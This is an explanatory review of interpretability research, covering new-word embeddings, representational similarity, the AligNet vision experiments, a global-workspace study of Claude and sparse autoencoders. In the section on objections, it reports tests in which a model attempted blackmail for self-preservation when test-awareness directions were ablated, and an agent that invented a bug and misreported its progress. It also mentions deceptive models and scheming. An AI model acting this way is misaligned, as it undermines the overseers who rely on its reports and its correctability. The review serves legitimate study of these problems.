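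Biologists already knew where those species belonged, so this result checks the method without adding to biology. Goodfire considers such checks an advantage of scientific models, because the models are trained on data from the physical world and researchers can compare what they find inside them with known facts. Eric Ho's essay for the company describes recovering new biological principles as something "we can imagine". A discovery would require researchers to find a pattern that biologists had not described, and others to confirm it with an experiment that did not rely on the model.

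### New words for machine concepts

Schut and colleagues didn't need to name their concepts because grandmasters are exceptionally good at seeing patterns in positions, but the researchers suspect that other fields will need new language. Hewitt and colleagues propose coining words, on the premise that people and models categorize the world differently even where they seem to agree. In 2017, OpenAI found a neuron that tracked the sentiment of a text reasonably well, and it became known as the "sentiment neuron". Hewitt and colleagues think an unfamiliar name would have reminded researchers that what the neuron tracked probably differed from human sentiment in ways they had yet to discover.

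New words are useful even if existing words could describe anything at sufficient length, which Hewitt and colleagues agree may be possible. Without the word "house", people would have to repeat a long description every time, and they couldn't form compounds like "houseboat" or "courthouse". A useful word also has to apply in many situations while still being informative, so it can't be as detailed as a map of every circuit or as vague as "thing".

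Their method uses embeddings, the lists of numbers that a language model first turns its tokens into. The researchers add a new word to the vocabulary and write prompts that contain it. They pair each prompt with one response that fits the intended meaning and one that doesn't. Then they train only the new word's embedding until the model favours the responses that fit. Nothing else in the model changes, so it behaves exactly as before when the word is absent.

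They tried this on Gemma, a language model from Google. Two of the three experiments taught the model a human concept. In one of these, Gemma had to guess a number from 1 to 9. Random guessing would find the number within ten attempts 69% of the time (1 − (8/9)¹⁰ ≈ 0.69). Gemma kept answering 5 or 7, and had only about a 20% chance of finding it even after 100 attempts. A new word for "diverse" made its guesses much more varied.

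The third experiment tried to convey a concept from the model to people. Gemma scored several of its own answers to each question, and the researchers trained a new word on the highest- and lowest-scoring ones, so that it meant "good" by Gemma's scoring. When asked for a tiramisu recipe that was "extremely good" in this sense, Gemma wrote an effusive one, but it refused to give a recipe when asked for one that was "extremely not good". Over 50 samples of each kind, Gemma's scores averaged 3.8 out of 5 for the "extremely good" responses and 3.2 for the "extremely not good" ones. This reveals something about how Gemma scores answers, but the gap is small, and a person could probably have learned much the same by reading the answers it rated highest and lowest.

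In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) trained new words for seven simple concepts, including flattery, wrong answers and single-sentence answers. They measured how far each word moved the model, Gemma, from its usual behaviour towards the training examples. Gemma's usual answers averaged 42.9 sentences, and the single-sentence examples averaged 1.2. The word for single-sentence answers closed 98% of that gap, bringing the average down to about two sentences. Across the seven concepts, the words closed an average of 92% of the gap, although the word for long answers closed only 36%.

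The researchers then asked Gemma what the words meant. Models can give false accounts of themselves, as Claude 3.5 Haiku did when it explained how it adds, so the researchers tested each description by putting it in the prompt in place of the new word and checking whether it produced the behaviour. Longer descriptions closed 83% of the gap on average, while even the best single-word synonyms closed only 39%.

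One synonym for the single-sentence word was "lack". When the researchers asked Gemma for "a lack answer", the average length of its answers fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same request to Gemini 2.5 Flash, a different Google model, reduced the median from 37 sentences to 4. The researchers call "lack" a machine-only synonym because it works as a word for brevity in both models but not among people. Its effect doesn't explain how either model came to use the word this way, but the researchers still learned of the synonym from a model and could confirm its effect without relying on the model's description of it.

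### Teaching through conversation

*Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (Kim, Hewitt and colleagues, 2025) suggests using a model as a tutor in its own workings. The paper calls existing methods "inspective" because researchers open up a model that takes no part in the process. In agentic interpretability, the model would work out what the user knows and where they are confused, and use this to offer explanations over a long conversation. The user would gradually come to understand the model better.

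The paper, from June 2025, reports no experiment, and its examples are hypothetical. In one, a version of AlphaZero built on a language model talks with a chess player who understands sacrifices but struggles with complex positional play. The model introduces a concept called "super_chess_37", sets puzzles just beyond what the player can solve alone, and answers questions. The four grandmasters, by contrast, could only study the continuations they received. Researchers could test such teaching by asking the player to predict whether the concept applies to new positions, or by checking whether the player's rating rises.

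Kim and colleagues admit that the idea depends on a cooperative model. A deceptive model could mislead its student, and even an honest one can often explain little of its own behavior. They recommend inspective methods for high-stakes safety work, such as checking for hidden goals. They also suggest combining the two approaches, which is likewise untested and which they compare to brain surgery on a patient who is awake. Researchers would question a model while changing its activations, so that a dishonest model would have to keep its answers consistent with evidence from its own internals.

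They argue that now is the time to try, while models remain largely cooperative and mostly know what people know. That period may be short. Neel Nanda co-wrote the paper, and by the end of the same year *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, from his team at DeepMind, described hints of scheming in commercial models.

The method is also hard to evaluate because the human is part of it, which Kim and colleagues call being "human-entangled-in-the-loop". Another team could show AlphaZero's puzzles to four more grandmasters and compare the results. But in a conversation, the student's replies shape what the model says next, so each student in effect receives a different method. If one person learns more than another, the cause could be the model's teaching, or the student's questions or background. Kim and colleagues suggest that language models could stand in for students during early tests,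 which would be cheap and fast. But a model may already have the concept a person is supposed to learn, and the final test would still have to involve people.

### When the hotel's computers failed

In a post about the paper, Kim and colleagues present agentic interpretability as a strategy against gradual disempowerment, the slow loss of human influence as AI takes over more of what people do. David Bau made a related argument earlier, in a July 2024 talk called *Resilience and Interpretability*. The CrowdStrike outage, in which a faulty software update disabled computers worldwide, had just stranded him in Zurich and taken down the system that ran his hotel.

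The staff worked around part of the failure by letting guests into their rooms with master keys, assigning rooms on paper spreadsheets and taking payments through a separate card system. But the lights in Bau's room came on every hour and the heating went off, and the front desk could do nothing about it. Nobody there understood what the system was doing or was allowed to cut the power.

Bau distinguishes reliability (good performance on average), robustness (resistance to attacks that people can anticipate), and resilience (the ability to cope with the unexpected). He thinks resilience requires people to understand what an automated system does, have enough control to change or replace it, and have the power to act. He wants interpretability to provide all three for AI.

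The hotel example supports only part of this. The staff got guests into their rooms without having to read the software's code, because they knew what the software was for and had another way to do the job. Similarly, a hospital that loses its diagnostic AI needs doctors who can still diagnose, however well researchers understand the network. The lights example is a better case for interpretability because the system was still running and people had to change what it did.

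As an example of control, Bau points to his laboratory's work on editing models. When asked for doctors, one image generator had produced only men. His team found the vectors that the model used for male and female doctors, searched the line between them for a point that gave an even mix, and changed the model's weights so that "doctors" mapped to that point. OpenAI, by contrast, added hidden text to users' prompts without changing the model.

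Power is harder to provide, because a few companies control most of the largest models. Even a model that anyone may download can be too expensive to run. Bau estimated that running Llama 3 405B, an open model that Meta was about to release, would take about $2 million of hardware, even for a small experiment. His answer was the National Deep Inference Fabric, a shared service that lets scientists read and change the activations of large models without owning the machines. It can offer only models whose owners make the weights available, so outside researchers still can't use it to examine a company's closed models.

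## Comparing and matching how models and people represent the world

Some researchers in cognitive alignment want to measure how similarly models and people represent the world, and some want to make models' representations more like people's, which falls under what Been Kim calls controllability. They take many of their methods from cognitive science, the study of the mind across disciplines such as psychology, linguistics and neuroscience.

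Studies that compare or match how models and people represent the world have three different aims. One is to use models to study people. Researchers can swap one concept for another inside a network and watch its reasoning change. Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, describe such an experiment as still a dream in their own field. Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, says interpretability is creating new opportunities for linguistics and cognitive science. For this purpose, the model has to resemble people in whatever respect the researchers are studying.

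Another aim is to study models by using theories and experiments from psychology to form hypotheses about what a network might contain. A mismatch can be as informative as a match. The last aim is to change models so that they group and distinguish things as people do. For this purpose, a closer match is worth pursuing only if it brings some benefit, such as fewer mistakes on unfamiliar images.

### A cognitive revolution

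One argument for using psychology to study models comes from psychology's own history. In the 1950s, most academic psychologists were behaviourists, who explained behaviour by stimulus and response and saw no need to mention mental states. They could not explain well how people learn language, solve problems or hold things in working memory, and in the 1960s the "cognitive revolution" replaced their approach with the study of mental representations. Davies and Khakzar (2024), in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, argue that most research on deep learning is still behaviourist, because researchers assume that a model's outputs are enough to explain its abilities and risks. Davies and Khakzar count saliency maps as behaviourist too, because they relate inputs to outputs and leave out what happens in between. They think newer methods could lead to a similar revolution.

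To organise those methods, they use three levels of analysis that David Marr proposed for studying vision and the brain. The network that Nanda and colleagues trained on modular addition can illustrate these levels. At the level of computational theory, researchers describe the network's goal, which is modular addition. At the level of representations and algorithms, they describe its method, which is adding angles. At the level of implementation, they describe the weights and neurons that carry out the steps.

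Without interpretability, about all we can say at the middle level is that a network's representations are its vectors and its algorithm is the arithmetic it performs, which explains nothing. Davies and Khakzar divide interpretability work at this level into two kinds. Semantic interpretation looks for the properties that a model represents and uses, for example with a probe for French. Algorithmic interpretation looks for the operations the model performs on them, as Wang and colleagues did when they traced how GPT-2 small arrives at "Mary".

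This history is a good reason to look inside models, but researchers can't use it to predict what they will find there. Davies and Khakzar warn that nobody can know in advance which properties a model uses, or whether these are the ones that matter in human thought. In much early probing work, researchers searched language models for parts of speech, then grammar, then meaning, because older language software had processed text in that order. They had no particular reason to think these were the most important features of the new models. Sparse autoencoders remove the need to choose properties beforehand, but a person or another language model still has to name each feature afterwards, which reintroduces human concepts.

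### Measuring similarity

Researchers can't directly compare a model's activations with a person's judgements because the two are such different kinds of data. Representational similarity analysis instead compares the relationships within each. If a person considers a dog more like a cat than like a car, researchers check whether the model's vectors for the three have the same pattern.

They begin by choosing a set of items and finding out how similar people consider each pair, for example by asking for ratings out of ten. Then they show the model the same items, record its activations and calculate a similarity for each pair of vectors, often by multiplying matching entries and adding up the results. Finally, they rank the pairs in both lists and measure how well the rankings agree. With invented values for a dog, a cat and a car, the lists might look like this:

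| Pair | People's rating | Rank | Model's similarity | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog and cat | 9 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Dog and car | 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Cat and car | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 |

The usual measure of agreement is Spearman's rank correlation, which for rankings without ties is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of pairs and d is the difference between a pair's two ranks. Here n is 3 and the differences are 0, 1 and 1, so ρ = 1 − 12/24 = 0.5. Perfect agreement would give 1, and opposite rankings would give −1. Because the formula uses only ranks, it doesn't matter that people's ratings and the model's similarities are on different scales. However, three pairs are far too few for a reliable result, and the number of pairs grows quickly. THINGS, a collection that psychologists use, contains 1,854 objects, which make about 1.7 million pairs.

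The odd-one-out task is easier for people than assigning numbers. They see three images and pick the one that doesn't belong, which amounts to choosing the other two as the most alike. To predict a model's choice, researchers assume that the probability of picking a pair grows with the exponential of its similarity, s:

P(dog and cat) = e^s(dog, cat) / (e^s(dog, cat) + e^s(dog, car) + e^s(cat, car))

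With the model's similarities of 3, 1 and 2, the three exponentials are about 20.1, 2.7 and 7.4, which add up to 30.2. The model would have a 67% chance (20.1/30.2) of picking the dog and the cat as most alike and leaving out the car. It would leave out the dog 24% of the time and the cat 9%. If the similarity of dog and cat rose from 3 to 5, the probability of leaving out the car would rise to 94%. Adding the same amount to all three similarities would not change the probabilities, because the rule depends only on the differences between the similarities.

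### Teaching vision models that lizards are animals

Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues, in *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (2024; published in *Nature* in 2025), used this task to compare vision models with people and to change the models. They had noticed that these models capture the similarity between two breeds of dog but often miss broader relationships, such as that dogs and fish are both animals. One image classifier placed lizards close to some plants and fruits, which have similar textures, colours and backgrounds.

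Human judgements are expensive to collect, so the researchers first trained a "teacher" to imitate them. They took an existing vision model and learned a transformation of its vectors,

x′ = Wx + b

where x is the model's vector for an image, and W and b are a matrix and a vector that they adjusted until the choice rule matched people's answers on THINGS. They also matched people's uncertainty. If people divide almost evenly between two answers, the teacher should do the same, which a list of correct answers could not convey. A penalty kept W close to a simple rescaling, so that the teacher would not lose what the original model had learned about closely related images. On new triplets, the teacher made the same choice as people 61.7% of the time. Guessing would give 33%, and because people disagree with one another, the researchers put the highest achievable score at about 67%.

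The researchers could then use the teacher to label as many images as they liked. They clustered the photographs in ImageNet, a large standard collection, using the teacher's similarity scores. Then they repeatedly drew two images from one cluster and one from another, and recorded the teacher's probabilities for each choice. They called the resulting dataset AligNet and trained several other vision models to reproduce its probabilities, with a penalty for changing their weights too much.

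The researchers tested these models on Levels, a new set of judgements they collected from 473 people. Some image triplets came from broadly different categories, some came from a single category, and some had two images from one category and one from another. The table shows the share of triplets on which a model agreed with the majority of people, and how often one person agreed with the majority of the others.

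| Triplets | Models before | Models after | One person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadly different categories | 36–57% | 66–69% | 62% |
| Within one category | 46–63% | 59–63% | 66% |
| Across a category boundary | 70–94% | up to 93% | 89% |

The gains were largest on broad categories, as the researchers had expected. Some models even agreed with the majority more often than a typical person does, which is possible because a model trained on many people's choices can average out individual quirks. The models' uncertainty also became more like people's. On broad categories, its correlation with how long people took to answer rose from between −0.01 and 0.18 to about 0.5. Gemini 2.0 Flash and 2.5 Pro, two Google language models that accept images, did about as well as the better vision models had done before the extra training, so learning from language as well had not closed the gap.

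The change also made the models better at classifying images. Given one labelled example of each category, they classified new images more accurately in 32 of 40 comparisons, and one model's accuracy on a set of pet photographs rose 2.7-fold. All of them improved on photographs that models tend to misclassify and people don't, by up to 9.5 percentage points. They also did better when the test images came from different subgroups than the training images. These gains are good evidence that the method is useful, but weaker evidence that human judgements are the reason, since a student model can also improve by copying a strong teacher that has learned nothing from people. When one of the aligned models disagreed with an unaligned one, every participant sided more often with the aligned model. This supports the claim that its judgements are more human, but doesn't show how much that contributed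 to its accuracy.

The experiment also bears on the Platonic representation hypothesis, which Barez and colleagues group with universality among the field's core hypotheses. According to this hypothesis, different models converge on similar representations, perhaps because they all learn about the same world. If people's concepts were similar to those representations, models might come to resemble us without any special effort. But before the extra training, models with different training objectives represented the images quite differently, and the classifiers differed most. They became much more alike afterwards, but all of them had copied the same teacher, so this doesn't show that they would have converged on their own. Larger models might still converge without a shared teacher.

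### A workspace in Claude

A more surprising resemblance appeared in language models that nobody had trained to match psychological data. According to global workspace theory, which Bernard Baars proposed in the 1980s, the brain contains many specialised processors that work in parallel and outside awareness. A small part of their results enters a shared workspace that many other processors can read. People can report what is in the workspace, hold it in mind and reason with it, while tasks such as keeping one's balance don't need the workspace.

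Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for something similar in Anthropic's models, mainly Claude Sonnet 4.5. They started from the ability to report. For each layer, they calculated how a small change in the activations would affect the model's final layer, both at the current token and at later ones, and averaged the effect over a thousand prompts:

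J = average of (change in final layer) / (change in this layer)

The Jacobian lens multiplies an activation vector by the matrix J, and then by the weights that turn the final layer into scores for tokens. This gives a ranked list of words that the activation would tend to make the model say in some context. The averaging in J separates what a model could report from what it is about to say in one particular text. At any point, only about 25 of the lens's directions were clearly active. Gurnee and colleagues use the term "J-space" for the part of the activations that a few such directions can describe. It accounted for at most 10% of the variation in a layer.

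The lens is designed to select content the model can report, so the model's ability to report it is expected. The researchers therefore tested whether the same directions also did the other jobs of a workspace. In one prompt, Sonnet 4.5 had to complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The lens showed "spider", a word that appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 such questions, swaps produced the intended answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

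The researchers also tested whether changing activations outside the J-space would work as well. They built vectors for the unspoken concepts without using the lens, split each into a part inside the J-space and a part outside it, and swapped one part at a time over 90 questions. Swapping the inside part changed the answer as intended in 61% of trials, although that part held only about 10 to 15% of the vector's variation. Swapping the outside part did so in 28% of trials, and in only 6% when the researchers stopped the concept from re-entering the J-space in later layers.

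One test of whether many processes can read the same content replaced "France" with "China" in questions about the country's capital, language and continent, and the answers changed accordingly. This result was less consistent. Of 192 swaps involving countries, months, animals and numbers, 76 worked, or 101 at double strength. Swaps worked best for countries and worst for numbers, possibly because the model handles small numbers elsewhere or because the lens doesn't capture how it represents them.

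Some abilities did not depend on the J-space. After the model had read a passage in Spanish, the researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space. The model then said the passage was in French and, when asked for a famous author in that language, named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. It still continued the passage in fluent Spanish when asked to. When the researchers ablated the ten strongest J-space directions at each token, the model could still judge whether a text was positive or negative and answer multiple-choice questions, but it failed almost completely at questions that required an unspoken intermediate step. Gurnee and colleagues compare this to the difference between automatic and deliberate thought in people. They suggest that independence from the J-space could define what is automatic in a language model. That would make the comparison circular, because no task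 that needed the J-space could then count as automatic. The Spanish test avoids this problem because the researchers classified its tasks beforehand.

Dehaene and Naccache, who helped develop the theory's neuronal version, commented on drafts of the study and asked whether the model would also show "ignition", in which a stimulus near the threshold of awareness either spreads widely through the brain or dies away. In a test in the final version, the researchers gave the model a blend of the vectors for two countries, in sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit". In early layers, the activations followed the proportions of the blend. From a little over a third of the way through the model, they settled on one country or the other. Dehaene and Naccache still don't think ignition has been fully demonstrated. They also note that people can hold three or four items in working memory,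 whereas the J-space seemed to hold 25. Later tests with lists of unrelated words lowered that estimate to about six across all the layers.

Gurnee and colleagues study what researchers call access consciousness, which means only that information is available for reasoning, report and control of action. They don't claim that Claude has experiences. They also don't claim that the model reproduces the whole architecture of the theory, since they found no clearly separate processors, and a model has no loops within the computation of a single token. *Consciousness and cognitive access in LLMs* (Butlin, Shiller and colleagues, 2026), a commentary that Anthropic invited, finds strong evidence that some of the model's representations have a special role but calls for more evidence that they form a single workspace. Neel Nanda's invited commentary includes a replication of some of the findings on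 a model from outside Anthropic, so they are less likely to be peculiar to Claude.

### Objections to matching

Two systems can have the same pattern of similarities among their representations and still work differently. Rotating all of a layer's activation vectors together would preserve every similarity between them, but the next layer would need new weights to use them. The clock and pizza networks likewise both placed numbers on circles but used different algorithms. Representational similarity analysis therefore can't establish that two systems process information in the same way. Swapping concepts gives better evidence about processing because it shows what later parts of the model do with them, but large differences remain between people and the model in the workspace study. For example, people's working memory fades within seconds, while a language model can retrieve its earlier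 activations from anywhere in the text.

How much this matters depends on the researchers' aim. If they only want a vision model to sort photographs sensibly, they can ignore how it does so, but they can't if they want to learn about the brain. Dehaene and Naccache argue, however, that some details, such as whether a workspace has its own dedicated neurons, are largely irrelevant to whether a machine could process information consciously.

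Human concepts also don't guarantee good aims. In the title of Muttenthaler and colleagues' paper, "aligning" means making a model judge similarity as people do, and a model could do this perfectly while serving a harmful purpose. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 a test in which an AI assistant reads that an executive is having an affair and is planning to shut the assistant down. Before the model had written anything, the lens showed "leverage", "threat" and "survival", but also "fake" and "fictional". The model attempted blackmail in none of 180 runs. When the researchers ablated the directions for words related to testing, it did so in 13. It refused in the large majority of runs, often on ethical grounds, but in the others it used human ideas about shame and self-preservation to do harm.

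The defenders can reply that familiar concepts are easier to find and change. Gurnee and colleagues trained Haiku 4.5 to explain its ethical principles when interrupted mid-task and asked to reflect. They then tested it without interruptions on transcripts where an AI agent had invented a software bug and the model had to report progress. On a scale where 1 means presenting the invention as real, its average score fell from 0.25 to 0.07. Ablating directions for words such as "ethical" and "honestly" raised the score to 0.22, so most of the improvement depended on those directions. The researchers don't yet know how widely the method works.

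Matching models to people also risks replacing better concepts with human ones. If Schut and colleagues had first trained AlphaZero to represent chess as grandmasters do, they might have erased the ideas they hoped to teach. In the vision experiment, 8 of the 40 comparisons with a single example showed no improvement. Muttenthaler and colleagues agree that a perfect match may be undesirable, because human judgement contains flaws and contradictions and may vary between cultures. Their models also ignore context, which can change how things are grouped. For example, a dog might belong with a car if the question were what a family owns. *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment* (2026) has since examined this problem.

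A tool that describes models in human terms can hide what is unfamiliar to people, even if it doesn't change the model. The Jacobian lens lists only single tokens from the model's vocabulary, so a concept without a one-token name may appear as scattered fragments or not at all. Gurnee and colleagues report that they can't make sense of some lists and can't tell whether these are noise or content they don't recognise. They have begun to derive directions for longer phrases, which will help with concepts like "prompt injection" but not with ideas that people have no phrase for.

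## How the goal decides the method: sparse autoencoders judged by each standard

The Jacobian lens lists words because Gurnee and colleagues built it to find content that a model could report. Researchers looking for concepts that people have no words for would need a different tool, and a different way to tell whether it had worked. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) offers a general account of how a method depends on its purpose. (The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which standard statistics found signs of social emotion in brain scans of a dead fish.)

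On this account, an explanation is a surrogate, meaning a simpler model that stands in for the network. Before looking for one, researchers have to choose which questions it must answer, which forms it may take, and how to measure its errors. The best surrogate is the one with the lowest average error:

L(e) = average over questions q of D(the network's answer to q, e's answer to q)

where e is a candidate surrogate and D is the measure of error. For the network that adds three numbers, the questions were about what it would answer after a swap. The candidates were algorithms matched to places in the network, and D was 0 for a correct prediction and 1 for a wrong one, so 85 correct predictions in 100 give an L of 0.15. A probe for French answers questions about ordinary activations only. It can have an L near zero even if the model never uses the information, because none of its questions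 involve an intervention.

Once researchers have fixed all three choices, how well each surrogate does is a matter of fact, although several may tie for the best score. But the choices depend on what the researchers want, and someone could pick them so that a favourite explanation wins. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* therefore recommends that researchers report their choices.

### Five goals and six orientations

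The five goals lead to different choices on all three points. The table's second column gives the kind of question, the third gives the usual method and the form of explanation it produces, and the fourth gives the measure of error. The last column gives the closest of the six research orientations that Barez and colleagues distinguish.

| Goal | Typical question | Typical method | Test of success | Nearest orientation |
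|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehension | What does each part compute, and why did it form? | Reverse-engineering into circuits and formulas | The explanation can replace the parts it describes without changing the model's behaviour | Ambitious, developmental |
| Causal explanation | What would the model have done if this step had gone differently? | Interventions that test a proposed algorithm or cause | Predicted changes match real ones | Across time, for causes in training |
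| Safety and practical use | Will the model misbehave, and can we prevent it? | Probes, steering vectors, prompting | Better results on a proxy task than simpler methods achieve | Pragmatic |
| People learning from AI | What does the model know that we don't? | Concept vectors taught through examples, new words, conversation | People do better on new problems | None |
| Cognitive alignment | Does the model organise the world as people do? | Similarity comparisons, training on human judgements | Agreement with human judgements | None |

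The framework in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* fits the fourth goal only loosely. It excludes studies of what people understand, because they target a person's understanding rather than fidelity to the network. When Schut and colleagues taught chess concepts to grandmasters, for example, the relevant errors were the grandmasters'. The framework also excludes exploratory work, which generates hypotheses instead of testing them, and much of the work Olah and Bau defend is of this kind.

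Barez and colleagues divide the field differently partly because they ask how interpretability can make AI safer. In their ambitious orientation, researchers seek complete understanding mainly to rule out hidden dangers. Causal explanation has no orientation of its own, since ambitious researchers test their circuits by intervening and those who study models across time look for causes in training. Two orientations are defined by who or what does the explaining. In introspective interpretability the model explains itself, and in automated interpretability software does most of the analysis. Either could serve any of the five goals. Barez and colleagues rate ambitious work high for robustness to deception and low for scalability, and introspective work the reverse, but these ratings are judgements rather than measurements.

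### How a sparse autoencoder works

Researchers have tried sparse autoencoders for most of these goals, so the method is a good test of how much the standard matters. It addresses the problem that a single neuron responds to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder learns a long list of features, called a dictionary, and describes each activation vector with only a few of them.

It has two parts. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, write them as

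encoder: z = σ(x W₁ + b₁)

decoder: x̂ = z W₂ + b₂

where x is the model's activation vector, z lists how active each feature is, and x̂ is the reconstruction of x. W₁, W₂, b₁ and b₂ are numbers that the autoencoder learns. The function σ sets any value below a learned threshold to zero and leaves the rest alone. Each row of W₂ is the direction of one feature. Training minimises

loss = |x − x̂|² + λ × (number of active features)

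The first term is the reconstruction error, and λ is the price of using a feature.

Suppose an activation vector has two numbers, and on the word "dog" it is (3.4, 3.7). The dictionary has three features: "animal" with direction (1, 0), "household" with direction (0, 1), and "dog" with direction (0.6, 0.8). For simplicity, the encoder uses the same directions, and b₁ and b₂ are zero. For each feature, the encoder multiplies the matching entries of the vector and the direction and adds the products. This gives 3.4 for "animal", 3.7 for "household" and 0.6 × 3.4 + 0.8 × 3.7 = 5 for "dog". If every threshold is 4, only "dog" stays active. The decoder then returns 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4), which differs from the original by (0.4, −0.3), so the squared error is 0.16 + 0.09 = 0.25.

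If λ is 1, using "dog" alone gives a loss of 0.25 + 1 = 1.25. Using "animal" at 3.4 and "household" at 3.7 would reconstruct the vector perfectly, but the loss would be 2, so training selects the single feature. If λ is 0.1, the loss is 0.35 with one feature and 0.2 with two, so training selects the pair. The choice of λ alone determines whether the same activation is described as "dog" or "household animal".

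Designers have tried other ways to keep the number of active features low. Some designs penalize the features' total activity instead of the number of active features, which makes the activities too small. With a penalty of 1 per unit of activity, training would lower "dog" from 5 to 4.5, because the penalty would fall by 0.5 while the squared error would rise by only 0.25. The TopK design keeps a fixed number of features active for every input, which may be too few for a complicated input and too many for a simple one.

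The loss rewards accurate and sparse reconstruction. Researchers hope that the resulting features will also mean something to people, be used by the model, and help with tasks, but no term in the loss measures any of these. Each goal therefore requires different evidence that the features have these properties.

### Comprehension: is the list of features complete?

The dictionaries are long. Jørgensen and Hansen used ones with about 131,000 features for a single layer of Gemma 2, Google's language model, and the replacement model for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a related design, has 30 million. But only about 10 or 11 of the Gemma 2 features are active at a time, and a person can inspect that many far more easily than thousands of neurons. This is progress for anyone who wants to know what a model is doing on a given word.

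But a long list may be incomplete or divided in the wrong places. In the worked example with λ at 1, the "animal" feature is inactive on a text about a dog because the "dog" feature already carries that information, a problem called absorption. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, warn that an inactive feature doesn't mean the information is absent. A related problem is splitting, in which one concept is spread over several features, sometimes at different levels of detail. A bigger dictionary might replace "dog" with separate features for breeds, or for dogs in stories and dogs in news reports, so the number of features depends on the autoencoder as well as the model.

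Experiments on artificial data show how much an autoencoder's results depend on its settings. Chen and others (2026) generated data from 128 known features, so they could check which ones an autoencoder found. A TopK autoencoder recovered 98.4% of the known features when it could use 20 at a time, but 23.4% when it could use 50. Their own method, which makes assumptions about how often features occur, recovered 100% when those assumptions covered the data and 3.9% when they didn't. Nobody has a list of the true features for a real language model, so researchers can't check their settings this way.

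Some concepts may not be single directions. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied places numbers on circles. An autoencoder could cover such a circle with many features, each active on a short stretch of it. The resulting list might include "numbers near 20" and "numbers near 30" without showing that the numbers lie on a circle, which is the fact that explains how the network adds.

The features also leave out part of the activation. In the example, this remainder, (0.4, −0.3), makes up only 1% of the vector's squared length. But suppose the next layer computes 0.8 times the first number minus 0.6 times the second. This gives 0.5 on the original vector and 0 on the reconstruction, so an error of 1% has removed everything the layer uses. Reconstruction error is therefore a poor guide to how well a model would work if its activations were replaced by the features. The BatchTopK variant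 reconstructs activations better than TopK, but Lamsiyah and colleagues report mixed results against a third design when researchers measured the damage to Gemma's predictions.

Researchers are working on these faults, for instance with nested dictionaries that keep broad features alongside narrow ones. For now, sparse autoencoders give someone who wants a complete account of a model a useful but unreliable list of parts, plus an unexplained remainder. Some researchers who trace circuits between features include the remainder as a separate component, which at least makes the gap visible.

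### Causal explanation: what happens when researchers change a feature

To test whether a feature affects the model, researchers set its activity to a chosen value, decode the result and add back the remainder. Raising "dog" from 5 to 10 in the example gives (6, 8) + (0.4, −0.3) = (6.4, 7.7). Leaving out the remainder would be a second change, and researchers couldn't tell which of the two had affected the output.

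Jørgensen and Hansen provide some of the best recent evidence that features have the effects their labels suggest. They collected posts from eleven Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their questions by topic, and used each feature to predict tags. A feature predicted a tag if it was active on a large enough share of a post's words. Suppose 100 posts have the tag "baseball", and a feature picks out 80 posts, of which 60 have the tag. Then 75% of its predictions are correct, and it has found 60% of the baseball posts. The F1 score, which combines the two figures, is 0.67. Jørgensen and Hansen adjusted this score to make rare and common tags comparable, labelled the best-matching features with the tags, and turned up those features while the model was writing.

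The model did tend to write about the topic. The researchers had also filtered for features likely to affect the output, but steering worked only modestly worse without that filter. So features that detect a topic could often make the model write about it too. This surprised the researchers, since a feature could easily respond to baseball without influencing what the model writes.

A successful edit isn't enough to explain the model's ordinary behaviour, because it can identify the wrong mechanism. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a counterexample of this kind by Makelov and others. A model could contain two numbers, one that tracks a concept but isn't read by any later step, and another that strongly affects the output but is normally zero. On one input the pair is (2, 0), and on another it is (0, 0). A researcher looking for the concept tries the diagonal direction between the two numbers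 and copies the first input's value along that direction into the second input. The second pair becomes (1, 1). The output changes as expected, but only because the edit has switched on a number the model wasn't using.

Absorption also makes interventions harder to interpret. In the example, setting the "dog" feature to zero also removes the information that the text is about an animal, so either concept could be responsible for the effect. Features still pass a basic causal test, because researchers can often predict the effects of changing them. They are good places to look for a mechanism, but each proposed mechanism needs its own experiments.

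### Practical use: comparisons with probes and prompts

The most damaging results come from comparisons with simpler methods. In March 2025, DeepMind's interpretability team reported that ordinary probes detected harmful requests better than probes built from sparse autoencoder features. Lamsiyah and colleagues show that the result can depend on which method the features are compared with. Gallifant and others found that classifiers built on features beat those that used the model's activations at the last token of a text. When Kantamneni and others also tried ordinary probes that combine information from the whole text, the features' apparent advantage shrank. The two studies differed in other ways, so the choice of comparison method may not fully explain their different results.

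For steering, the main test is AxBench, which Wu and others, including Geiger, introduced in January 2025. A model must follow an ordinary instruction, such as writing a poem, while working in a concept such as baseball. Another language model rates each answer 0, 1 or 2 for fluency, for following the instruction and for including the concept, and the overall score is the harmonic mean:

score = 3 / (1/fluency + 1/instruction + 1/concept)

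An answer rated 2, 2 and 1 scores 1.5. A zero on any of the three ratings makes the score zero, so a fluent answer full of baseball scores zero if it doesn't include the poem. Wu and others concluded that even simple baselines did better than sparse autoencoders, and that prompting did best by a wide margin.

Jørgensen and Hansen revisited the question in May 2026. They suspected that the labels, which language models had generated from examples of each feature's activity, were part of the problem. With labels from the Stack Exchange tags, steering with features came close to the benchmark's results for LoRA, a common fine-tuning method that trains a small set of added weights. It still did worse than prompting.

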